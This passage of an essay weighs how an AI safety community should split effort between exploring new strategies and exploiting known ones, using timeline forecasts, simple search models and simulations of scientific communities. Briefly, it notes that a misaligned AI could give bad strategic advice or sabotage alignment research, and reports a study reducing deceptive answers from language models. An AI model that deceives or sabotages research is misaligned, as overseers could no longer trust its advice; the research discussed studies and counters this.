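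Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for a long time with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

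Other forecasters are in between. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

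These people are forecasting different milestones, and a discovery about strategy might stay useful for a while after any of them. Still, treating three of the dates as firm deadlines, counted from the end of November 2026, shows how much depends on the forecast:

| Deadline | Longest search that pays in the running example |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2027 | About 2 months |
| Start of 2030 | About 6 months |
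| Start of 2040 | About 26 months |

So even someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast can justify some exploration, such as writing out a few plans as scenarios, but founding a research field to look for new theories would take far too long.

The forecasts move quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months later, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's estimate implied. A forecast that can move three years in three months is a poor basis for a plan that works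 with only one deadline. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Working as if time were short

The organisation with either three or twenty periods does better to keep to its known project for three periods and search only if the early deadline hasn't arrived. If the deadline arrives, the organisation has lost nothing. Otherwise, it has 17 periods left, and searching then gains 2.2 units. The expected gain from waiting is 0.88 units, compared with 0.76 for searching immediately. Searching immediately would be better only if the late deadline were more likely than the early one.

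The main argument for working on short timelines first is that people who prepare for an early deadline that doesn't come can still prepare for a later one, while people who wrongly expect a late deadline will run out of time to prepare.

A commenter on Ord's essay gave further reasons to aim work at short timelines. If AI research is fully automated soon, the world will still look much as it does now, so it is easier to aim work at the right companies and methods. Early automation is also riskier, so there is more risk to reduce, and work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if automation comes later. The commenter put the chance of full automation at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

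The argument for waiting is weaker for projects that work less well when they start late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives as examples outreach to students, support for politicians in junior offices, and building an AI safety community in China. All of these take years to produce results, so people who want the results in 2035 have reason to begin before they know that they have until then.

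Ord makes a similar case for writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives in that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. With the commenter's numbers, it would keep closer to half. Even after that reduction, a project that would otherwise be three times as good as the alternative could still be the better choice. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stay with it about half the time.

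Long timelines may also give people more influence. Forethought, a research group, separates two ways to improve the future:

- the reduction in the chance of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one
- the improvement in a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one

An argument that mentions only how much risk people can remove leaves out half of the first product. Two of Forethought's researchers therefore estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated:

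| Full automation by the end of | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Somebody who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The 2027 figures are lower mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are lower mainly because the researchers expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by then.

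Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry and skilled people are scarce. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. People trying to improve a future without a takeover should focus on even longer timelines, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which seems more likely on longer timelines.

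The estimates are a weak basis for this, because the researchers disagree about the absolute values by a factor of three to five and say that on a different day they might have ranked the short timeline highest. Growth in the field may be a better reason to value long timelines. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which provides much of AI safety's support, at 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other donors would also have longer to take up the problem, so each contribution might make less difference.

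People also disagree about which timelines the field neglects. Ord suspects that those already working on AI safety do too little for long timelines. Another commenter on the essay thought short timelines were neglected, because so much research on problems other than alignment doesn't explain how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Both could be right if alignment researchers plan mostly for the next few years and those working on other problems plan much further ahead.

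So far the deadline has been something people can only forecast, but a pause like the one Lifland and colleagues want could delay it. In the running example, lengthening the horizon from five periods to seven would make the search worthwhile again.

### How far a field has developed

The value of a search also depends on what earlier researchers haven't found. Rozendal and colleagues expect the total value of research at each level, from values through strategy to tactics, to follow an S-curve. The value rises slowly at first, because nobody has sorted out the main questions and the level above is still unclear. Researchers who don't know what they want to achieve will spend much of their time on strategies for the wrong goal. As both become clearer, each good result suggests several new questions and progress speeds up. It slows again when researchers have answered the big questions or found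 that they can't.

Once research at one level has matured, research one level down becomes more valuable. If the value produced at each level follows a logistic curve, a common kind of S-curve, then the value of a little more work is proportional to V(1 − V), where V is the share of the level's total value that researchers have already produced. Suppose two levels have the same potential and develop at the same speed. If strategy research has produced 80% of its value and tactics research 30%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.21, so the next researcher should work on tactics. Strategy would have been the better choice when it was at 50% and its figure was 0.25.

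Rozendal and colleagues turn this into a rule that researchers should work at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information. In 2019 they thought this level was strategy. They applied the rule only to the next researcher or dollar. They wanted some people to stay at the other levels, partly because a moral philosopher can't easily become a policy analyst and partly because later findings may reopen old questions.

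The model is hard to apply because an S-curve is flat at both ends. Slow progress in strategy research could mean that the field is young and needs more people, or that it has run out of answerable questions and researchers should leave. One commenter took the second view, that this kind of research had already found nearly all the major considerations it could reliably find. The commenter told Convergence Analysis, the organisation behind the post, that it could disprove this by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years.

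Much has been published since then, including the nine strategic visions and Plans A to E. These show that there was still useful work to do, although a sceptic could say that they mostly organise familiar options. November's forecasts are a better sign that new information can still change strategy, since a few weeks of evidence changed what several informed people thought the field should do.

A field can also be mature in one part of strategy research and not in another. Convergence Analysis later divided strategy research into mapping the possible interventions and consequences, combining interventions into strategies, modelling what each strategy would cause, and prioritizing between strategies. Mapping is exploration, and the group suggests doing it by looking for a hybrid of two known interventions, exaggerating part of one, or trying something unrelated to either. Researchers would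 typically do the four tasks in order but often return to earlier ones. For instance, someone who models a treaty and finds that nobody could verify it has to go back to mapping.

### Learning strategy by acting

Rozendal and colleagues argued that the information gained by acting under strategic uncertainty is worth less than it seems, because acting can also do harm. An advocate who approaches the wrong policymakers, or the right ones badly, may make governments less willing to take the subject seriously. Desk research is safer because it leaves more time to correct mistakes before anyone acts on its conclusions.

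Commenters objected that people learn strategy largely by acting. One expected progress to look more like executives debating their company's plans than Newton working out mechanics, and was pessimistic about outsiders considering in the abstract how to divide resources between existential risks. Rozendal partly agreed, saying that talking to policymakers or working inside an institution can teach a lot with little risk, but that trying to make big changes without understanding the situation is dangerous. Rozendal added that companies also base their strategies on a good deal of research, and can judge from their profits whether a strategy works.

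That last point weakens both positions, because AI safety has nothing like profit to correct either people who act on a bad strategy or researchers at their desks. Small actions with quick results are probably the best way to learn. The original post suggests near- and medium-term AI policy for this, since it still teaches advocates something and is less likely to do lasting damage.

The post also names conditions under which people should act before they have finished thinking. One is that the danger may come too soon for a new strategy to produce results. In 2019 the post expressed reluctance to assume this, because hurried actions such as raising the alarm without nuance can do long-term harm. Another is that someone else may be about to do something hard to reverse, such as adopting a premature national AI policy. Both conditions look more pressing in late 2026 than they did in 2019.

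### What AI labour does to the cost of a search

AI could offset a short deadline by making the search itself faster. If it halves the length of the search in the running example, the break-even horizon falls from six periods to three. The organisation with five periods should then search after all, for an expected total of 5.4 instead of 5. But this depends on what else AI changes:

| Effect of AI | Searching pays with more than |
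| --- | --- |
| None | 6 periods |
| The search takes half as long | 3 periods |
| The search takes half as long but is half as likely to succeed | 5.5 periods |
| The search takes half as long, and the known project becomes twice as productive while the possible discovery does not | 10.5 periods |

Using AI to search faster helps much less if it overlooks unusual ideas. AI may even strengthen the case for exploitation if it speeds up familiar work more than exploration.

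OpenAI's internal figures suggest that AI labour is better at familiar work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and says that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

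People still mostly chose what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning remained a rare use of OpenAI's agents between January and August. The company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports this and quotes a researcher with "no confidence" that people will keep their advantage in ideas for long. Part of the rise in success rates may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

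The best evidence for cheaper exploration comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

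For problems like these, halving the effort of a search is a cautious assumption. However, the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. AI's speed at reaching good results is improving much faster than its ability to reach new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the problems themselves and made success easy to check, whereas nobody can score a treaty proposal against a test set.

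Evidence on choosing and pursuing ideas is less encouraging. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models reused existing ideas in its research tasks. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose follow-up experiments to seven recent papers. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' favourites matched the auditors' top choice more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model listed.

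*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. They explored too little, even though they had the budget to explore more. The papers' human authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were judging, but the agents' logs show their behaviour directly.

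For strategy, AI can probably already greatly reduce the work of mapping. Even if only 73 of 415 suggestions are original, a person can read all 415 in a day or two. AI may also help with modelling and drafting scenarios. There is much less reason to rely on it to choose the best option. A community that uses the same few models to generate ideas may also get familiar ones.

AI that speeds up the search may also bring the deadline closer. If it halves the search time in the running example but cuts the horizon from five periods to two and a half, the search still isn't worthwhile, because the horizon is only five times as long as the search, as before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's model and assumed that the trend would continue, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

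### Which questions can wait for AI

If AI will soon make searching faster, it can make sense to postpone the search. In the running example, with enough time left, waiting for AI to halve the length of the search is better than searching now if the wait is shorter than three periods. Each further halving saves less time, so the second is worth a wait of only one and a half periods, and the third three quarters of a period. If a search takes three months today and its length halves every three months, the organisation should wait six months and then start.

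Postponing strategy work until AI can help with it works only if there is a period when AI is good enough to help and people can still act on its advice. Forethought expects that if automation comes by 2027, there will be little time to use controlled human-level AI before superintelligence arrives. Later automation would probably proceed more slowly and leave more time. Postponement is therefore most dangerous on short timelines, where it would also save the most human effort. A misaligned system could also give bad strategic advice, which would be even harder to detect than sabotaged alignment research.

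People can prepare for this period by starting work they don't expect to finish. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can later direct capable AI systems to continue it. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement of what to study. In strategy, an unfinished agenda could be a list of cruxes, with notes on what evidence would settle each.

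The best questions to leave until AI can help are those that nobody needs answered before then and that depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, such as how to divide the benefits of an economy run largely by AI. Questions about projects with long preparation times can't wait in the same way. For example, an excellent AI-written treaty won't help if the technology for verifying it is still two years away.

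People also need to decide in advance how to judge AI advice and who will have access to it, since they can't safely leave those decisions to the AI. And they can't wait until AI is able to tell them whether to slow its development, because by then much of the time a slowdown could have gained may already be lost.

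## Exploration by a community instead of one decision-maker

In the running example, a single organisation pays for a search and is the only one to benefit from it. Now suppose *m* people each have a project that yields 1 unit per period. One of them spends the first period searching, with the usual 10% chance of finding an option worth 3 units per period, and then tells the others, who can all switch to it. The group gives up one unit of work, and in every later period each member expects 1.2 units instead of 1. The search is worthwhile when 0.2*m*(N − 1) > 1, or

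N > 1 + 5/*m*.

| People who share the result | Break-even horizon | Group's expected gain with five periods | Explorer's own expected gain with five periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 periods | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 periods | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 periods | 7 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 1.05 periods | 79 | −0.2 |

Sharing results therefore makes exploration worthwhile even when time is short. With a deadline at the end of 2027, an organisation working alone can justify a search of about two months, but ten that share the result can justify a search of more than eight months. The eight-month figure assumes that all ten can use the discovery. If only three of the other nine can, the break-even horizon rises from 1.5 periods to 2.25.

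A group can also run several searches at once. With ten people and only two periods, seven should search in the first period if each has an independent 10% chance of success. If all seven would look in the same place, one searcher is enough.

### Why individuals explore too little

The last column of the table shows why a community may explore too little. With five periods, the explorer gives up 1 unit and expects to get 0.8 back, while each other person gains 0.8 without giving anything up. People who count only their own output won't explore. With twenty periods, a person gains 2.8 units by exploring but 3.8 if somebody else does it, so each has a reason to wait. Economists would call what the explorer learns a public good, because everyone can use it whether or not they helped produce it, and people usually provide too little of such goods.

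Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who are left to make their own choices and found that they explore inefficiently. In some situations, encouraging unpopular and risky work would improve the results. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes this as a free-rider problem and explores another possible cause in the way research groups form, produce work and dissolve. If risky projects usually fail, the groups that choose them will tend to disappear, and science can become more cautious without any scientist deciding to be. In the running example, nine searches out of ten find nothing, so an organisation that needs results before its next grant would usually have none.

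Many people in AI safety care about what others achieve, so they have less incentive to free-ride than the people in the example, but they still need salaries and publications. The community could pay explorers for what they give up, and with ten people and five periods it would have 7 units of gain to pay them from. A salary would work better than a prize for success, because a prize would have to be ten times as large and most explorers would never receive it. But the people who benefit may not set up such a scheme themselves. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, quoted in FQxI's *Risky Business*, thinks self-governing scientists "won't choose the reward scheme that makes science most efficient".

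### Kitcher's prize-seekers

Selfishness can also spread people out across methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so if each chemist picks the better method, nobody will be building models if crystallography fails.

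Suppose that *n* of N chemists use crystallography, which then works with chance p₁(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here p₁ is its chance with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Model-building has the same formula with p₂ and the remaining N − *n* chemists. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the chances add up. The best number for crystallography is then

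*n* = (*k*N + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2*k*.

The community should divide its chemists between the methods unless this formula gives N or more. It should therefore divide them when there are many chemists, when extra people help quickly, or when the methods are about equally promising.

Kitcher then replaces the truth-seekers with chemists who want only to win a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. If adding people raises a method's chance of success quickly enough, the chemists settle into a ratio close to p₁ to p₂. The table shows the results for 100 chemists with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1.

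| Chemists | On crystallography | On model-building | Chance of finding the structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pick the better method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Seek the prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |
| Divide in the best way | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |

Prize-seeking fails when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose each method has little chance of success with a few people and reaches its full chance only with 30. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, a single chemist who leaves crystallography cuts their chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%, so nobody leaves. If ten leave together, each has a chance of nearly 0.8%. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors can help by taking their whole staff with them when they change direction.

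The model requires chemists to know each method's prospects and how many people use it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of rough everyday judgements. But Michael Weisberg, on the web page *Division of Cognitive Labor* about his work with Ryan Muldoon, argues that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes such models behave quite differently. A forum post, *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, replies to Kitcher that truth-seekers also have reason to choose neglected areas. That is true of anyone who wants the community to find the answer, rather than personally back the likeliest method. People in AI safety often choose work this way, asking where one more person would help most. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. A researcher who wants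 to work on a neglected approach still needs an employer or funder to pay for it.

### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who, unlike Kitcher's chemists, have to discover their options. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid is a research approach, and its height represents the importance of what the approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and see only their immediate surroundings.

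Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving around. "Controls" ignore one another and climb whenever they find a slope. "Followers" prefer higher neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. Mavericks did by far the best. Four hundred of them explored 90% of the important squares within 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored only 17% in 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the total to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought that the mavericks had also stimulated the followers to explore. Since being a maverick is probably more expensive, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

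Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers would move to a visited square that was merely as high as their own, so a lone follower took one step, saw the square it had just left, and went back and forth forever. With both rules repaired, successful groups of ten took about equally long whichever rule they followed, but only the controls always found both peaks:

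| Rule | Groups that found both peaks in 2009 (average time) | Groups that found both peaks after the repairs (average time) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 95% (6,075 rounds) | 100% (107 rounds) |
| Follower | 0% | 79% (123 rounds) |
| Maverick | 99% (80 rounds) | 75% (121 rounds) |

In groups of 200, the controls explored 84% of the important squares in 200 rounds, compared with 51% for the mavericks and 29% for the followers. Alexander and colleagues also counted each type's discoveries separately in mixed groups. When 50 mavericks joined 100 followers, the share of important squares discovered by the followers fell slightly, from 23% to 21%, so the mavericks added their own discoveries but didn't stimulate the followers to make more.

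Whether scientists should copy one another depends on the landscape. Alexander and colleagues built a version in which the value of each part of an approach depended unpredictably on the other parts. Adopting other people's improvements barely affected the quality of the final approaches there, but it sped up progress considerably in a more orderly landscape. Nobody knows which kind of landscape AI safety has, but a technique that works in one safety plan may well be useless in another.

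There may still be a good case for mixing explorers with people who develop what the explorers find. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists would do best if all of them were explorers, but Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, attributed this result to implausible assumptions. In Thoma's model, a mixture does better, as long as scientists can change topics fairly easily and know something about work unlike their own. The more flexible and informed they are, the more the mixture helps. A community that wants to benefit from explorers should therefore make it easy for others to switch to the topics that explorers find.

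### How much researchers should tell one another

Sharing results immediately, as the running example assumes people should, can end exploration too soon. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. The researchers put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they think is best, so two of them test the new one. There is a 16% chance that both get mildly discouraging results. If that happens and everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher drops to 46%, and all four work on the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would have been at 56% and tested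 the new treatment again.

Zollman simulated this with groups of up to about ten researchers. In some groups, each researcher saw only the results of their two neighbours in a ring, while in others everyone saw all the results. The groups in rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer connections were generally slower and more reliable.

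*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) shows that extreme starting beliefs can also preserve variety, because researchers who hold them take longer to give up on a theory. But if researchers are stubborn and also see few results, they may never agree. In Zollman's historical example, an influential 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and they largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers until Warren and Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

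Sparse communication has an advantage only on hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group found it 99.1% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

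AI safety resembles the hard cases in some ways. Only a few teams work on any one approach, they run few decisive tests, and the best approaches may not look much better than the rest. But learning a hundred times more slowly would be a serious problem for a community that may have only a few years. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers can avoid this slowdown by sharing everything, as long as some of them keep testing the less promising option or everyone waits for stronger evidence before abandoning it.

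In Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, each scientist usually picks the option with the best average so far but sometimes tries the other one. Scientists connected in a ring do better than a fully connected group if they rarely try the other option, but worse if they try it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the differences between networks shrink as the problem gets easier. The preprint *The Mix Matters* finds that moving towards the opinions of people who disagree harms inquiry only when scientists favour exploitation.

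A community may also benefit from sharing results only at intervals. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups did best when members saw one another's solutions only every third round. They explored on their own in between and could still copy a good solution. Research teams could do something similar by working on a question separately and comparing answers on an agreed date.

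### Why organisations drift towards exploitation

Even an organisation that wants to explore may do less of it each year. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) explains that returns from exploration are less certain than returns from exploitation, take longer to arrive, and often appear in a different part of the organisation. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore see exploitation succeed sooner and more often, and do more of it. As it gets better at its current work, new ideas also look worse by comparison. A series of sensible steps may then leave the organisation very good at something that no longer matters.

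March simulates an organisation with a set of official beliefs. New members gradually adopt these beliefs, while the organisation learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate. The organisation ends up knowing more if members adopt its beliefs slowly, because it has more time to learn from theirs. Some staff turnover also helps. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but more of what they know is new to the organisation. As in Zollman's rings, differences of opinion last long enough to be useful.

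March also considers contests in which only the winner counts. Standard training usually raises average performance and makes it less variable. A higher average helps against one rival, but when there are many rivals, the winner usually has an unusually good result, so an organisation that gives up variability may win less often. AI safety is similar if one excellent approach would be enough, because the community's best result then matters more than its average.

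### Funders, training programmes and social circles

March's account fits several features of AI safety. One funder supplies more than half of the field's money, so its preferences affect what everyone explores. A funder has more power over exploration than a discouraging result does, because a researcher whose grant ends has to stop, while a scientist in Zollman's simulations can keep testing an unpopular treatment they still believe in. Keeping researchers apart won't preserve much variety if they all apply to the same funder.

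Training programmes speed up the adoption of official beliefs. MATS, for example, pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors, which teaches exploitation efficiently. Newcomers quickly learn which questions the field takes seriously and can contribute within months. But a newcomer with an unusual idea may drop it before anyone else has learned from it. Newcomers also mostly join projects that already have a mentor, which preserves the field's existing balance. A programme could keep the benefits and lose less variety by asking participants to write down their own view of the problem before they read the standard ones, and by reserving some places for projects that no mentor proposed.

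Shared social circles have a similar effect. If researchers live in the same few cities and discuss every new result within days, one respected person's doubts about an idea can reach everyone before anybody has tested it. Close contact also spreads good ideas quickly, which matters when time is short. We don't know how strong these effects are in AI safety, and we can't estimate it from the simulations, because they leave out nearly everything else about a real community.

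Funders are in the best position to correct the balance, since they can see many projects at once and don't have to do the exploring themselves. They could set aside a small part of their budget for competent proposals that they consider unlikely to work. If they can't tell which of these are best, they could choose by lottery, which also keeps them from basing every grant on their own taste.

### The neglected-approaches programme

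AE Studio, a software company, has made this kind of exploration its explicit strategy. It originally planned to use its consulting profits to fund work on brain-computer interfaces that would make people more capable. In December 2023 it published its "neglected approaches" agenda for alignment. AE Studio argues that there are many plausible ways to work on alignment, that the field has explored only a small part of them, and that nobody knows which will succeed. It therefore looks for promising ideas that few others are pursuing and tries them out. Its consulting income also makes it less dependent on what the usual funders prefer.

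The programme's best-known result is self-other overlap, which draws on research into human empathy. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio trained language models to have similar internal activity when processing matching statements about themselves and about someone else. They tested the models on a story in which a burglar asks where to find a valuable object. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in one model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in two larger ones, with little or no loss of general ability.

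These effects are large, but the test is narrow. A model might give the honest answer only because it confuses the burglar's position with its own and names the room it would choose for itself. AE Studio has also studied when language models claim to have subjective experiences, which is less directly connected to preventing a catastrophe. So far the programme has shown that a small group can turn an unusual idea into a testable technique. It hasn't yet produced something that the rest of the field should obviously switch to, but that would be the most likely outcome for a long shot even if the strategy were sound.

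The obvious reply to the programme is that some approaches are neglected because they are poor. How much neglect tells us depends on whether people made up their minds independently. Suppose 10% of unusual ideas are good, and a researcher who examines an idea takes it up 20% of the time if it is good and 5% of the time if it is poor. Ten researchers have not taken up a particular idea:

| Why nobody took it up | Chance that the idea is good | Horizon at which a search breaks even for ten people |
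| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody examined it | 10% | 1.5 periods |
| One person rejected it and the others followed | 8.6% | About 1.6 periods |
| All ten examined and rejected it independently | 2% | About 3.5 periods |

The bacterial theory of ulcers was neglected largely because so many researchers relied on the same study. Anyone who wants to revive a neglected approach should therefore find out who rejected it and why. If the reason was a lack of computing power or capable models, it may no longer apply. Even an idea that ten people independently rejected can be worth a short trial if ten people would use the result, whereas an organisation working alone would need 26 periods to justify the trial. Explorers should also publish their failures, because otherwise the next group can't tell whether an idea failed or was never tried.

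## How organisations have divided their effort and changed course

Few organisations record how much time they spend looking for better options, so estimates of how a community divides its effort are rough. The best figures come from the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good.

A footnote in *How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?* estimates that roughly 9% to 12% of that community's resources went to cause prioritization around 2022. This is the work of comparing whole problem areas, such as global health and AI risk. The estimate leaves out the search for new projects within each area, so it isn't directly comparable to the same report's model, which would give search more than half of all effort.

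The report also looks at how AI companies chose designs. Google spent an estimated 10% to 30% of the computing power for its T5 language model on experiments with smaller models, mostly to compare designs. OpenAI spent 12% of the computing power for GPT-3 on smaller models, though perhaps only to check for problems. These shares look similar to the community's, but a company can test a design on a small model within days. Strategists have no equivalent test, so the similarity doesn't show that 10% is the right share for them.

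### A count of staff in 2025

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, measured effort in staff rather than money. It used staff lists and its own judgement to estimate how many full-time workers ten organisations in the effective altruism community each had for prioritization, and sorted their work into three types. It treated global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (which include AI) as the main causes.

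| Type of work | What people compare | Full-time workers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within-cause | Projects inside one cause | 198.1 | 89.4% |
| Cause | Whole causes | 19.5 | 8.8% |
| Cross-cause | Projects from different causes | 3.95 | 1.8% |

The 8.8% is a share of the people who do prioritization, while the earlier 9% to 12% is a share of all resources, so the figures are similar only by coincidence.

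Rethink Priorities defined within-cause work generously, counting 45 grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and 32 workers at GovAI, a research centre whose staff mostly study AI policy and don't rank projects. Without these two groups, the within-cause share is still 84%.

The figure for cause prioritization is much less reliable, because the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford supplied 15.8 of the 19.5 workers and closed later in 2025. If nobody has replaced those workers, cause and cross-cause work together have fallen from about 11% of the total to 3.5%.

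A reader objected that the result depends on how finely one divides the causes. If AI and pandemics were separate causes, people who compare them would count as doing cause prioritization. Rethink Priorities replied that these people still wouldn't be comparing either one with animal welfare, so the community would still be neglecting the broadest comparisons. The reply seems right, but the objection matters for AI safety, where people usually choose between theories of change within a single cause. The count groups people who compare a moratorium with technical research together with people who compare two grant applications in the same subfield.

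Another reader defended concentrating on single causes. Someone choosing between two chicken campaigns doesn't have to decide how much a chicken matters compared with a human, as they would if one option were a malaria programme. The reader thought the same held for AI, because the better of two projects often stays better whether human-level AI is 5 or 50 years away. The AI example is less convincing, because outreach to students could easily be better than an urgent security project if human-level AI is 50 years away and much worse if it is 5. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that avoiding an uncertain comparison doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

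The best way to divide effort depends on how much causes differ from each other and how much the projects within them differ. People should choose a cause first if causes differ a lot and the projects within each differ little, but compare projects directly if a few outstanding ones are scattered across several causes. Rethink Priorities proposes measuring this variation, which would itself take some cross-cause work.

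### Two earlier complaints

An essay from around the end of 2016 argued that the community explored too little. Its author guessed that fewer than 100 people did exploratory research, at a cost of less than $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy alone expected to make about $100 million in grants that year and eventually as much as $400 million. The essay argued that research should grow along with the budget, because a discovery is worth more when it can redirect more money. It especially encouraged people to found experimental organisations, since founders learn things that desk researchers don't. One reader thought $10 million was probably too little and $100 million too much.

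In 2020, *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* complained that almost a decade of effective altruism had barely changed its list of top causes. The author, who had run the community in London for four years, scored five kinds of research out of ten:

| Research | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Broad investigation and comparison of causes | 5 |
| What people with different ethical views should prioritise | 0 |
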